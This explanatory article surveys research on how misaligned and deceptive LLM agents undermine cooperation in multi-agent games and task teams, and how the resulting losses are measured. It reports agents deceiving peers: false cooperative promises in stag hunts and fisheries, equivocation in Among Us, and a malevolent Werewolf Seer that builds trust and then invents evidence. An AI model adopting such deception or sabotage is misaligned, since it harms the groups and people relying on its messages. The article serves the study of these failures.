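# How misaligned and deceptive agents break cooperation in multi-agent systems, and how the damage is measured

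## Groups of agents and the games used to test them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal in steps. At each step, it reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, takes an action or writes a message, and receives the result. Several such agents that share an environment or act on one another's messages form a multi-agent system. Researchers and companies use these systems to write software, answer questions and plan work. A group can fail in a way that a lone agent cannot, because one member that pursues a different goal or misleads the rest can make the shared task go wrong even when the others do their part.

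In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four LLM agents played a hunting game. Each agent sent one word to the group and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each would earn 10 points. In one trial, the experimenters replaced Agent 2's language model with a fixed script that always promises to hunt the stag and always hunts a hare. In the first round, all four agents sent words of cooperation, and the other three hunted the stag. Agent 2 hunted a hare and earned 3 points, while the others earned nothing, so the group earned 3 points instead of a possible 40. Agent 2 also earned less than the 10 points it would have received by keeping its word.

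The three losing agents could rely only on what the others told them, and most agent groups work the same way. People build these groups largely so that agents can specialise. The survey *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (2024) contrasts a single agent, where one model handles the whole request, with groups in which each model handles one part. Once the work is split, an agent's only information about the other parts is often what the other agents write. El Mir and colleagues point out that common software for building agent groups, including AutoGen, has no mechanism for verifying these messages. The agents may not catch errors either. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an LLM agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as a valid premise, where a person might question it, and each later agent then builds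 on the error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, add that if different companies supply the agents, nobody controls the whole group, and some members may be faulty.

### Coordination, social dilemmas and division of labour

How much harm one member can do depends on what kind of task the group has. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals. They speak of miscoordination when agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and of conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. (Their remaining category, collusion, covers settings such as markets, where the agents do cooperate and should not.)

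In a coordination problem, the members want the same outcome, and each does best by cooperating if the others do. The only obstacle is that no member knows what the others will do.

In a social dilemma, each member gains by holding back, but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines it by two properties: each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, and both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Public goods games extend this dilemma to groups, whose members can enjoy a shared return while contributing too little to it, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes. In one such game, from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents can each put up to 20 tokens a round into a common pot.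 The pot yields nothing until it holds 800 tokens, then gives every agent 40 tokens a round, including any that contributed nothing.

Coordination problems and social dilemmas differ in what a self-interested member would do if it were certain that everyone else would cooperate. It would cooperate in a coordination problem but still defect in a social dilemma. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) describes the same difference in terms of motive: players defect in the Stag Hunt out of fear that their partner will not cooperate, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma out of both fear and greed. Reassurance can therefore solve a coordination problem, but it does not remove the temptation to defect in a social dilemma.

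Other groups divide the labour, with each agent doing a different part of one job. For instance, one writes a program and another tests it. These agents may have nothing to gain by holding back and no need to guess what the others will choose. The result depends on whether each part is right and whether the next agent notices any mistakes.

Researchers use four settings again and again to study these situations.

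### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which a hunter leaves his post in a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) ranks the payoffs in the two-player game from highest to lowest as hunting the stag together, hunting a hare, and hunting the stag alone. When each player makes a definite choice, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player gains by switching alone. Either both hunt the stag or both hunt hares. Both players prefer the stag outcome, so their interests don't conflict, and the only advantage of hunting a hare is safety.

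El Mir and colleagues use a four-agent stag hunt that requires unanimity. An agent earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag, 3 points if it hunts a hare, and 0 if it hunts the stag while any other agent hunts a hare. Each trial lasts five rounds, and the agents see all earlier messages, choices and payoffs from that trial. They are instructed to maximise their own score.

Whether hunting the stag makes sense under these rules depends on how much a player trusts the others. Suppose the player believes that each of the other three will independently hunt the stag with probability p.

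- The chance that all three do so is p × p × p, or p³.
- Hunting the stag is therefore worth 10p³ points on average, while the hare is worth 3 for certain.
- The stag pays if 10p³ ≥ 3, that is, if p³ ≥ 0.3, which means that p must be at least about 0.67.

A player who has no idea what the others will do, and so sets p at 0.5, can expect only 1.25 points from the stag and should take the hare. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff from the stag is 7.29 points. These figures assume that the other three players choose independently. The player needs a 30 per cent chance that all three cooperate in the same round, so if they always made the same choice, as copies of one model might, p = 0.3 would be enough.

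*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold version, in which the hunt succeeds if at least M of the N players, rather than all of them, choose the stag. A stag hunter earns 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while a hare hunter earns 2 either way. The paper generalises the calculation to this case. If S is the probability that at least M − 1 of the other players choose the stag, the stag is worth 4S on average, which is at least as good as the hare when 4S ≥ 2. With five players and a threshold of three, a player needs two of the other four to choose the stag, so the probability p that each of them does must be at least about 0.39. If the same game required all five, p would have to be at least 0.84.

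The table shows this calculation for three published games, assuming that agents choose independently. One is a ten-player unanimity hunt without communication between agents, from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*.

| Source of the game | Stag hunters needed | Payoffs: successful stag, hare, failed stag | Lowest p at which the stag pays |
|---|---|---|---|
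| Liu and colleagues | 3 of 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.39 |
| El Mir and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 10, 3, 0 | 0.67 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.84 |
| *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* | 10 of 10 | 20, 12, 0 | 0.94 |

Requiring unanimity also lets any one player stop the group from catching a stag. In the three-of-five game, by contrast, two players can hunt hares and the other three still get their stag.

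Two further differences affect any comparison between the versions. In Liu and colleagues' version, agents move in turn, and each reads the reports of those who moved before it in the same round. An agent reports its move, not a promise about a later one. The instructions also ask agents to help the group reach the best outcome. An agent that hunts a hare because it doubts the others is following El Mir and colleagues' instructions, but it is less clear that it would be following Liu and colleagues' instructions.

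### The shared fishery

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, is a social dilemma that unfolds over time. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built it around a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish there for up to 12 months, with instructions to optimise their income in the long run. A month runs as follows:

1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
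2. The simulation carries out all catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random.
3. A moderator announces who caught how much, and the agents talk. (The experimenters can switch the announcement off, which allows an agent to hide its catch.)
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the fish stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and there is nothing more to catch. Two other versions of the simulation, one with sheep on a common pasture and one with factories on a river, use equivalent mathematics.

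Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Because the fish double, the threshold is half the stock. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of the five agents. If the agents keep to this limit for 12 months, each catches 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month and share the catch equally, each gets 20 tons and the game ends.

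An agent can gain by overfishing slightly, even if it shares the cost of letting the lake recover. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons from the full lake and the other four take 10 each. That leaves 49 tons, which grow to 98. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If all five share the cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. Over the two months, the overfisher gains 0.6 tons, the other four lose 0.4 tons each, and the group loses 1 ton overall. Larger excesses do more damage. If one agent takes 30 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 60 tons, and repeating those catches, 70 tons in all, would empty it the next month.

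Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent in the fishery has a reason to limit its catch, because what it takes now reduces what it can take later. This makes the fishery a less severe dilemma than a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Agreement on a number

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) studies agreement by itself because agents that plan or decide together must generally reach a common decision before they can complete the task. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reduces the problem to picking a whole number between 0 and 50. Every honest agent starts with a random number. In each round, every agent sends all the others a proposal with a short public reason, reads the others' proposals and reasons, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

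A consensus is valid if, when the vote succeeds, all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. If the vote succeeds without meeting these conditions, the consensus is invalid. If the rounds run out first, there is no consensus. For example, if four honest agents start with 12, 30, 30 and 41 and all settle on 30, the consensus is valid. If they compromise on 28, close to their average, it is invalid because none of them started with 28. Without this rule, a group that followed a disruptive member to a number that member made up would count as a success.

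Honest agents have no reason to prefer one number to another, so the game is a pure coordination problem. When honest agents fail at it, the cause cannot be greed.

### The task team

The last setting is the closest to ordinary use. Huang and colleagues test six existing teams of two to five agents whose members have different roles. One team has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and another has two debaters and a judge. The teams also differ in how their members communicate. In a linear team, work passes one way from member to member. In a flat team, all members exchange messages in both directions. In a hierarchical team, a member at the top, such as the judge, receives the work of several others.

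The tasks are 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. The experimenters score the team's final output from 0 to 100. The agents receive no points themselves, so they face no temptation like the one in the fishery. A bad agent harms the team by passing on poor work.

### Cheap talk

Agents send messages in all four settings, but some messages deserve more trust than others. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and it binds nobody. The one-word broadcast before the stag hunt is cheap talk, and so is a promise made during the monthly discussion at the lake. El Mir and colleagues cite two classic results on cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can carry information, and Joseph Farrell showed in 1987 that it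 can help players settle on one of several equilibria.

In the unanimity game, for example, a player that receives no messages may put p at 0.5 and hunt a hare. If all four players say "stag" and believe each other, p rises well above 0.67, the stag becomes the better choice, and everyone does what they announced. Each player also has a good reason to keep its word, because if the others believe it and hunt the stag, it earns 10 points by joining them and 3 by hunting a hare. A selfish player gains nothing by lying, since the hare is worth 3 whatever the others do. A player is therefore right to believe the others if it takes them to be self-interested and to understand the rules.

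The same reasoning is weaker at the lake, where an agent that promises to take 10 tons and takes 30 profits, at least for that month, from the restraint of those who believed it. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports GovSim runs with four agents, one of them made uncooperative. It lists this conduct as strategic deception, in which an agent planning to defect makes promises that sound cooperative but bind nobody. The announcement of the catches, if the experimenters leave it on, restrains such an agent, as does the prospect of further months. In a task team, the message is often the work itself. Unlike a stag hunter who hears the word "stag", a tester can check the coder's program by running it, although this does not reveal every error.

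Trusting the broadcast is also risky in the stag hunt. A player that does so gives up a certain 3 points for a chance at 10, and it gets nothing if any of the three words it hears is a false "stag".

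## Faulty, selfish, malicious and deceptive agents

An agent may send a false "stag" message because it misread the rules, wanted the safe 3 points, or wanted to harm the other hunters. Those who believed the message earn nothing in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might fix a misreading but would not stop an agent that wants the hunt to fail.

A disruptive agent is any member whose behavior lowers the group's result, whatever the reason. These agents differ in their goals, actions and messages.

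| Kind of agent | What it wants | What it does | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | The group's goal | Makes mistakes | What it takes to be true |
| Selfish | Its own gain | Whatever pays it best, including cooperating when that pays | Anything from an open demand to a false promise |
| Malicious | The group's failure | Harmful acts, even at a cost to itself | Anything from an open threat to a false promise |
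| Deceptive | Any of these goals | Any of these acts | Things that give others false beliefs and so help it reach its goal |

In the shared fishery, any of these agents might take 30 tons from the full lake instead of 10, and the lake loses the same extra 20 tons whatever the reason. A faulty agent miscalculates its share. A selfish agent wants the extra fish. A malicious agent wants the lake to collapse, and it would keep overfishing even if restraint earned it more. Any agent that promised to take 10 tons, so that the others would hold back while it took 30, is also deceptive.

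A faulty agent is still honest, because it pursues the group's task and reports truthfully. A selfish agent does not always disrupt cooperation. In the stag hunt, for example, a selfish player cooperates if it trusts the others to do the same. Agent 2 in El Mir and colleagues' trial followed a script and so had no goal, but it gave up points by breaking its word, which fits a malicious goal better than a selfish one.

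### Open greed and well-meant lies

An agent is misaligned if its goal differs from the one its designers or the group intend. Misalignment concerns the goal, while deception concerns what the agent leads others to believe, so either can occur without the other:

- **Aligned and honest.** A tester reports every bug it finds and misses a few.
- **Misaligned and honest.** An openly greedy agent announces that it will take 30 tons of fish a month, and takes 30.
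- **Aligned and deceptive.** A hunter knows that one member of the group is wavering. It tells everyone that all the others have already agreed, so that they will dare to hunt the stag. If they believe it, each earns 10 points.
- **Misaligned and deceptive.** An agent promises to take 10 tons and takes 30.

Agents with shared goals sometimes send misleading messages. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents whose goals were fully aligned deceived in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for competitive agents and 19.31 per cent in mixed groups. The competitive agents also withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, so the gap between aligned and competitive agents was even wider when measured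 per opportunity to deceive.

These figures don't show that the aligned agents lied for the good of the group. Impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one among the aligned agents, and the ratio was roughly the reverse among competitive agents. Many of the aligned agents' false messages may therefore have been careless rather than well meant. Whether careless false messages count as deception depends on the definition.

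### The Byzantine agent

El Mir and colleagues call their scripted agent Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, the study of systems made of many connected computers. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes several generals who have to reach a common decision when some of them may be traitors.

The practical problem was a computer system with a failed component that may send conflicting information to different parts of the system. Lamport and colleagues thought engineers often overlooked this kind of failure. In the story, a traitorous commander orders one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. Traitors may also stay silent or misreport what they heard. They "may do anything they wish", and the loyal generals need a procedure that works regardless.

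Calling an agent Byzantine assumes the worst about its behavior, whatever its motive, so the term can apply to a broken sensor or a saboteur. A procedure that withstands any one Byzantine agent also withstands any one faulty, selfish, malicious or deceptive agent. With ordinary unsigned messages, this protection requires more than two thirds of the agents to be loyal. It also assumes that every loyal agent follows the procedure exactly, which an honest LLM agent may fail to do.

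El Mir and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for failure they describe as strategic rather than arbitrary. In a milder version of their experiment, the agent breaks its promise only half the time. Trials with such an agent measure the harm from one kind of conduct, and an agent free to act in other ways could do more harm.

### Does deception need intention?

Philosophers usually say that it does. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, start from James Mahon's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To deceive, on this account, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They then restate a version for artificial agents by Francis Rhys Ward and others. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

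1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T falsely believes the claim.
3. S does not believe the claim.

Belief and intention are hard to observe in a program, so the definition ties both to behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it chooses its policy because that policy secures the outcome. If the outcome had been certain anyway, the agent would have accepted another policy.

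Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

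In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 points by defending, because it escapes attack, and only 1 by retreating. Defending when weak meets the definition of deception, even though the signaller makes no statement, for three reasons. The target treats the weak signaller as strong, and would have attacked had it observed the weakness. The signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and earn 3 points if the target were certain never to attack. The signaller also knows that it is weak.

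To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what each agent would have done in different circumstances. Sahbane and colleagues checked every possible setting of their toy games by program, and they warn that such checking may become intractable in larger ones. Researchers who study long conversations between LLM agents mostly use definitions that need less information:

- *When Agents Lie* (2026) compares what an agent publicly announces with what it then does. The same model departed from its announcements anywhere from 0 to 98.6 per cent of the time, depending on the game, so a rate from one game says little about the model in another.
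- *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures belief misalignment, the gap between what a listener believes about the speaker and the speaker's true state. According to the paper, this comes closer to human intuitions about deception than existing measures do.
- *The Traitors* (2025) looks for emergent deceptive behaviour. It defines this as conditional strategies that the prompts do not specify, that persist across interactions and that adapt to changing social dynamics. This definition concerns the origin of the behaviour more than its effect on anyone's beliefs.

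In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a program inverts the choices of a corrupted agent. If the agent chooses the stag, for example, the program changes its public report to "hare" and carries out that move instead. A separate call to the same model writes a plausible reason for the substituted move, and the agents that move later see no sign of the change. Liu and colleagues call such an agent corrupted rather than adversarial because the model itself had no adversarial intent.

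The table applies three tests to this agent and to three others.

| Agent | Does it intend to mislead? | Does its act differ from its announcement? | Do listeners end up with a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that always says "stag" and hunts a hare | No, a fixed script has no aims | Yes, every time | Yes, until they stop believing it |
| An agent whose stag a program turns into a hare | No | No, the report matches the executed move | Only about what the model chose |
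| A coder that sincerely calls a broken program correct | No | It announces no act | Yes |
| An overfisher that calls its large catch "reasonable" to avoid blame | Yes | It announces no act | Yes, if the phrase works |

The inverted agent is closer to a faulty agent than to a liar because it had the intended goal, but something went wrong between its choice and its action. The script meets the behavioral criteria for lying but has no intention to deceive.

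A script is an adequate stand-in for a deceptive agent in tests of how much a false message harms a group, because the harm doesn't depend on the sender's intention. Intention does matter for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere. The script sends "stag" even when it gains nothing by doing so, whereas an agent that deceives for a purpose can tell the truth whenever that serves it better.

### Deception in Among Us

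The scripted experiments don't show how LLM agents mislead when nobody dictates their words. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies this in a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing a set of tasks or by voting out every impostor. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

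Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with four to eight players each, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostors. Every player used Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, then sorted what the players said in meetings into three forms of deception. Falsification means stating something false, concealment means leaving out a relevant fact, and equivocation means misleading with vague but technically true language. A fourth label covered missing or unreadable text.

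Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the utterances, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent, with the rest missing or unclassified. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that this pattern arises because safety training penalises outright falsehood but mostly does not penalise vagueness.

The 91.2 per cent figure for equivocation is less secure than the finding that outright lies were rare, because none of the four labels fits a clear and honest statement. The study reports rates of deception for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the equivocation may be vague talk by players with nothing to hide. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 utterances, but this measures only agreement on which of the available labels to choose.

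The rules of the game also affect which kinds of deception can appear. In a meeting, agents can only speak. When Shi and colleagues let their agents stay silent, 61 to 93 per cent of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead. Researchers who classify only messages would miss most of that planning.

Milkowski and Weninger found little evidence that deception helped the impostors. None of the three forms predicted who won, and the odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, so more equivocation was associated with neither better nor worse odds of winning. Equivocation did rise with the number of ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which they interpret as a response to suspicion. Part of this correlation may arise because games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. Impostors won more often than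 crewmates overall, but they have the easier task. The results also come from one model and may not carry over to others. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a testbed on the same game and evaluated 18 models.

### Private goals in Werewolf

In Among Us, the impostor role gives an agent both its goal and its need to deceive. Researchers can separate the two by changing an agent's goal while keeping its role the same. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, did this in the party game Werewolf by giving players benevolent, individualistic or malevolent private goals. Its abstract reports that misaligned agents often achieved their own objectives, and that the effects were larger for agents in more powerful roles.

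*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same game and the same three kinds of goal. Two Werewolves play against a village of four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they equal the other survivors in number.

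Fauchard and colleagues changed the goal of one player at a time. They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model. A benevolent player wants its own team to win, even if that involves lying, so a Werewolf that lies to the village is aligned with its team. An individualistic player is selfish and cares only about staying alive. A malevolent player secretly wants its own team to lose.

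When every player was benevolent, the village won 70.75 per cent of games on average. One selfish player on the village side lowered the village's win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average, and by 37 points in the worst case. A malevolent Seer lowered it by as much as 57 points.

How much a selfish agent hurts its team depends on its powers. With Qwen 3.5, the village won 70 per cent of games when everyone was benevolent, 73 per cent with a selfish Villager, and 33 per cent with a malevolent one. A selfish Villager has little to withhold, but a selfish Doctor can use its protection on itself. Qwen's Doctors protected themselves 5.7 per cent of the time when benevolent and 38 per cent when selfish. With Llama 3.3, the village won 20 of 30 games with a benevolent Doctor, 12 with a selfish one and 9 with a malevolent one. The malevolent Seer typically reported some true findings to gain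 trust, then invented evidence against innocent players.

Malevolent goals on the village side produced a statistically significant loss in all 12 combinations of role and model, while selfish goals did so in only one, the Doctor played by Qwen. (The p-values are attributed to Fisher's exact test in the text but to a chi-square test in the table's caption.) With 30 games per setting, even Llama's fall from 20 wins to 12 was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so the study is too small to show that the other selfish agents were harmless.

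Fauchard and colleagues also found no significant improvement in selfish players' survival, which fits poorly with the workshop paper's claim that misaligned agents often achieved their goals. Keeping quiet avoids the Werewolves' attention, but other players may take silence as a sign of guilt.

### Planning around a disruptive agent

Agents can adjust when they know that one member of their group is selfish or malicious. Suppose one agent in the four-player stag hunt is certain to hunt a hare. If it tells the others, they hunt hares as well, and the group earns 12 points. If it says it will hunt the stag and they believe it, the group earns 3. A successful stag hunt earns 40 points, so the defection alone reduces the group's total by 28 points and the lie by another 9.

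In the fishery, a warning is worth more. If an agent openly insists on 30 tons a month, the other four can cut their catches to 5 tons each. The total stays at the sustainable 50 tons, the lake refills every month, and the group lands 600 tons over the year, although 360 of them go to one agent. Now suppose that the same agent promises to take 10 tons and takes 30. The others take their usual 10 each, and the lake recovers only to 60 tons, which allows a sustainable catch of 30. Even if they discover the lie straight away, the greedy agent's 30 tons now use up the whole of that catch. The others must stop fishing altogether just to hold the lake at 60, and the group lands 400 tons over the year. (Both totals assume that nobody empties the lake in the last month.)

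Open disruption can still do severe damage, as the 28 lost points show, but honest agents can base their response on true information. A deceptive agent corrupts the information they use to plan. Once they suspect a lie, they may also doubt true messages, because they can't tell which sender is lying.

The aligned Werewolf players rarely suspected that another player was misaligned. Twice in each day's debate, Fauchard and colleagues asked every player whether anyone was pursuing a goal that didn't belong to its role, and explained what such a goal might be. In every setting, more than 90 per cent of the aligned players' answers were no.

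Experimenters who rely on the agents' messages also have difficulty identifying an agent's goal. Fauchard and colleagues found that players' public statements were much alike whatever their goals, and that how often players spoke didn't consistently indicate their goals either. The secret votes were more revealing, and changed markedly when a player was malevolent.

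## Measuring how much a group loses

Researchers measure a group's loss by comparing its result with a disruptive agent to a baseline, which is the result the group would have achieved otherwise. To obtain the baseline, they can replace the disruptive agent with an honest one, remove it without a replacement, or replace it with an agent that does nothing.

The choice of baseline can change the measured loss considerably. In an invented example, a team completes 80 per cent of its tasks with four honest agents and 76 per cent with three. It completes 70 per cent if the fourth agent is idle, because the others still hand it work and wait for it, and 50 per cent if the fourth agent is a deceiver. The loss from the deceiver is therefore 30 percentage points compared with four honest agents, 26 compared with three, and 20 compared with the team that has an idle agent.

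| What the deceiver is compared with | Baseline | Loss | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest fourth agent | 80% | 30 points | The cost of having a deceiver where a helper could have been |
| No fourth agent | 76% | 26 points | What the team would gain by expelling the deceiver |
| An idle fourth agent | 70% | 20 points | The harm the deceiver does beyond leaving its own work undone |

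All three figures describe the same deceiver, but the largest is 50% larger than the smallest. In the Werewolf experiments, for example, Fauchard and colleagues compared a malevolent Seer with a benevolent one. Part of the loss of up to 57 percentage points probably comes from the village not having a helpful Seer's findings, which would also happen if the Seer stayed silent.

Removing an agent can also change the task. In the unanimous stag hunt with four players, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if each of the other players cooperates with a probability of at least 0.67. With three players, this threshold falls to 0.55 because each hunter relies on only two others. A smaller group might therefore do better partly because its task is easier.

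Researchers must also decide whose results to count. When four agents in the shared fishery cut their catches to make room for an openly greedy one, the group still lands 600 tons over the year, as it would if all five fished equally. Measured by the total catch, the greedy agent does no damage, even though the four honest agents land 240 tons between them instead of 480.

### Points, percentages and the guessing floor

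Once the baseline is settled, there are three common ways to express the drop:

- **Absolute drop:** baseline − disrupted result.
- **Relative drop:** (baseline − disrupted result) ÷ baseline.
- **Drop above the floor:** (baseline − disrupted result) ÷ (baseline − floor), where the floor is the score that guessing would reach.

Suppose a group answers yes-or-no questions and its accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The absolute drop is 30 points and the relative drop is 33 per cent. But random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the group started only 40 points above chance and has lost 30 of those points, or 75 per cent. On programming problems, where guessing almost never works, the same fall would be a loss of about 33 per cent whether or not chance is subtracted.

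The drop above the floor can exceed 100 per cent. If a deceiver steers the group to the wrong answer so often that accuracy falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the drop is 125 per cent, and the group does worse than the 50 per cent it would get by guessing. The measure is unreliable when the baseline is close to the floor. A fall from 55 to 52 per cent counts as a 60 per cent loss, although a few unlucky answers could produce it.

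Counting failures instead of successes also changes how large the loss appears. When the success rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, successes drop by a third, but failures quadruple, from 10 to 40 per cent. The rise in failures may matter more for a group that handles payments, for example.

A group can also finish its task but take longer or waste resources. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists time or steps taken and wasted resources alongside the completion rate as measures of coordination. A deceptive agent that makes the others redo all their work could leave the completion rate unchanged. In a task with many rounds, a final score also leaves out how long the group lasted and whether it recovered.

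### Performance as disruptive agents increase

All these figures describe a group with a fixed number of disruptive agents. To see how the damage grows, researchers can keep the group's size constant, replace honest agents with disruptive ones one at a time, and plot performance against the share of disruptive agents. The tolerance threshold is the largest share at which the group still reaches a performance level chosen in advance.

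The table shows two invented groups of ten agents.

| Disruptive agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, group A | 90% | 88% | 85% | 55% | 30% | 28% |
| Success, group B | 90% | 78% | 66% | 54% | 42% | 30% |

The groups would seem almost equal in an experiment that tested them only with three disruptive agents. But if the job requires 80 per cent success, group A tolerates two disruptive agents and group B tolerates none. If the job requires only 50 per cent, both tolerate three. A tolerance threshold therefore means little unless the required success rate is also stated.

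The stag hunt has an abrupt threshold. The three-of-five version can still succeed with two defectors, provided that the other three keep hunting stag, but the unanimity version fails if anyone defects.

Distributed computing uses stricter thresholds. According to Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern's *Distributed computing meets game theory*, work on fault tolerance has aimed to guarantee certain goals as long as the number of "bad guys" stays below a bound, such as one third or one half of the group. Unlike such a guarantee, a threshold read from an experimental curve covers only the behavior the experimenters tried, in the positions where they placed the disruptive agents. It is also usually based on averages, which can hide large differences between runs.

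### The prices of anarchy and malice

Game theorists can calculate losses from the rules of a game without running an experiment. Their measures usually count costs, so a higher number is worse.

The oldest of these measures, the price of anarchy, covers only the loss caused by selfishness. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) defines it as the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the social optimum, the lowest total cost the players could reach by working together. If the optimum is 100 and the worst equilibrium costs 150, the price of anarchy is 1.5.

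Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), added malicious players to a selfish group and defined two more ratios:

- **Price of Byzantine anarchy:** the cost of the worst equilibrium with b malicious players, divided by the social optimum without any.
- **Price of malice:** the price of Byzantine anarchy divided by the price of anarchy.

If the worst equilibrium in the example rises to 300 when malicious players join, the price of Byzantine anarchy is 3 and the price of malice is 2. For a whole class of games, the price of anarchy and the price of Byzantine anarchy are each the largest ratio that any game in the class produces. The total excludes the malicious players' own costs, because otherwise a malicious player could raise it by hurting itself.

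The definition of equilibrium must also change, because selfish players may not know that they have malicious neighbours. In what Moscibroda and colleagues call a Byzantine Nash equilibrium, no selfish player can lower the cost it expects by changing only its own strategy. The total, however, is the sum of the players' actual costs, which are higher than the players expect when a lie succeeds.

Their example is a game about computer viruses. Each computer's owner either installs protection, which costs 1, or leaves it unprotected. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. The owner of an infected computer loses L. In a network of n computers, the owner of a computer in a connected cluster of k unprotected computers has an expected loss of L × k/n. A selfish owner therefore installs protection if the cluster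 would otherwise contain more than n/L computers, and is indifferent if it would contain exactly n/L.

For example, 100 computers could form a square grid of ten columns, with L = 10 and every second column protected. Each unprotected column is then a cluster of 10, and each computer in it has an expected loss of 10 × 10/100 = 1, the same as the price of protection. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The total cost is 100, made up of 50 for protection and 50 in expected losses.

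A planner could reduce the total cost to only 55 with the same 50 installations by protecting computers in a checkerboard pattern, so that every unprotected one is isolated. Selfish owners wouldn't keep to this pattern, because anyone with protection could drop it, join a cluster of at most five computers, and face an expected loss of at most 0.5 instead of paying 1.

Now suppose that some computers in the protected columns belong to malicious owners, who claim to have installed protection but haven't. Each of these computers connects the unprotected columns on either side of it. Just one turns two columns of 10 into a cluster of 21, which raises the expected loss for each of the 20 computers with honest owners from 1 to 2.1.

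| Liars | Largest cluster | Total cost to the others | Compared with no liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 21 | 121 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 32 | 164 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 43 | 229 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 54 | 316 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 55 | 320 | 3.20 |

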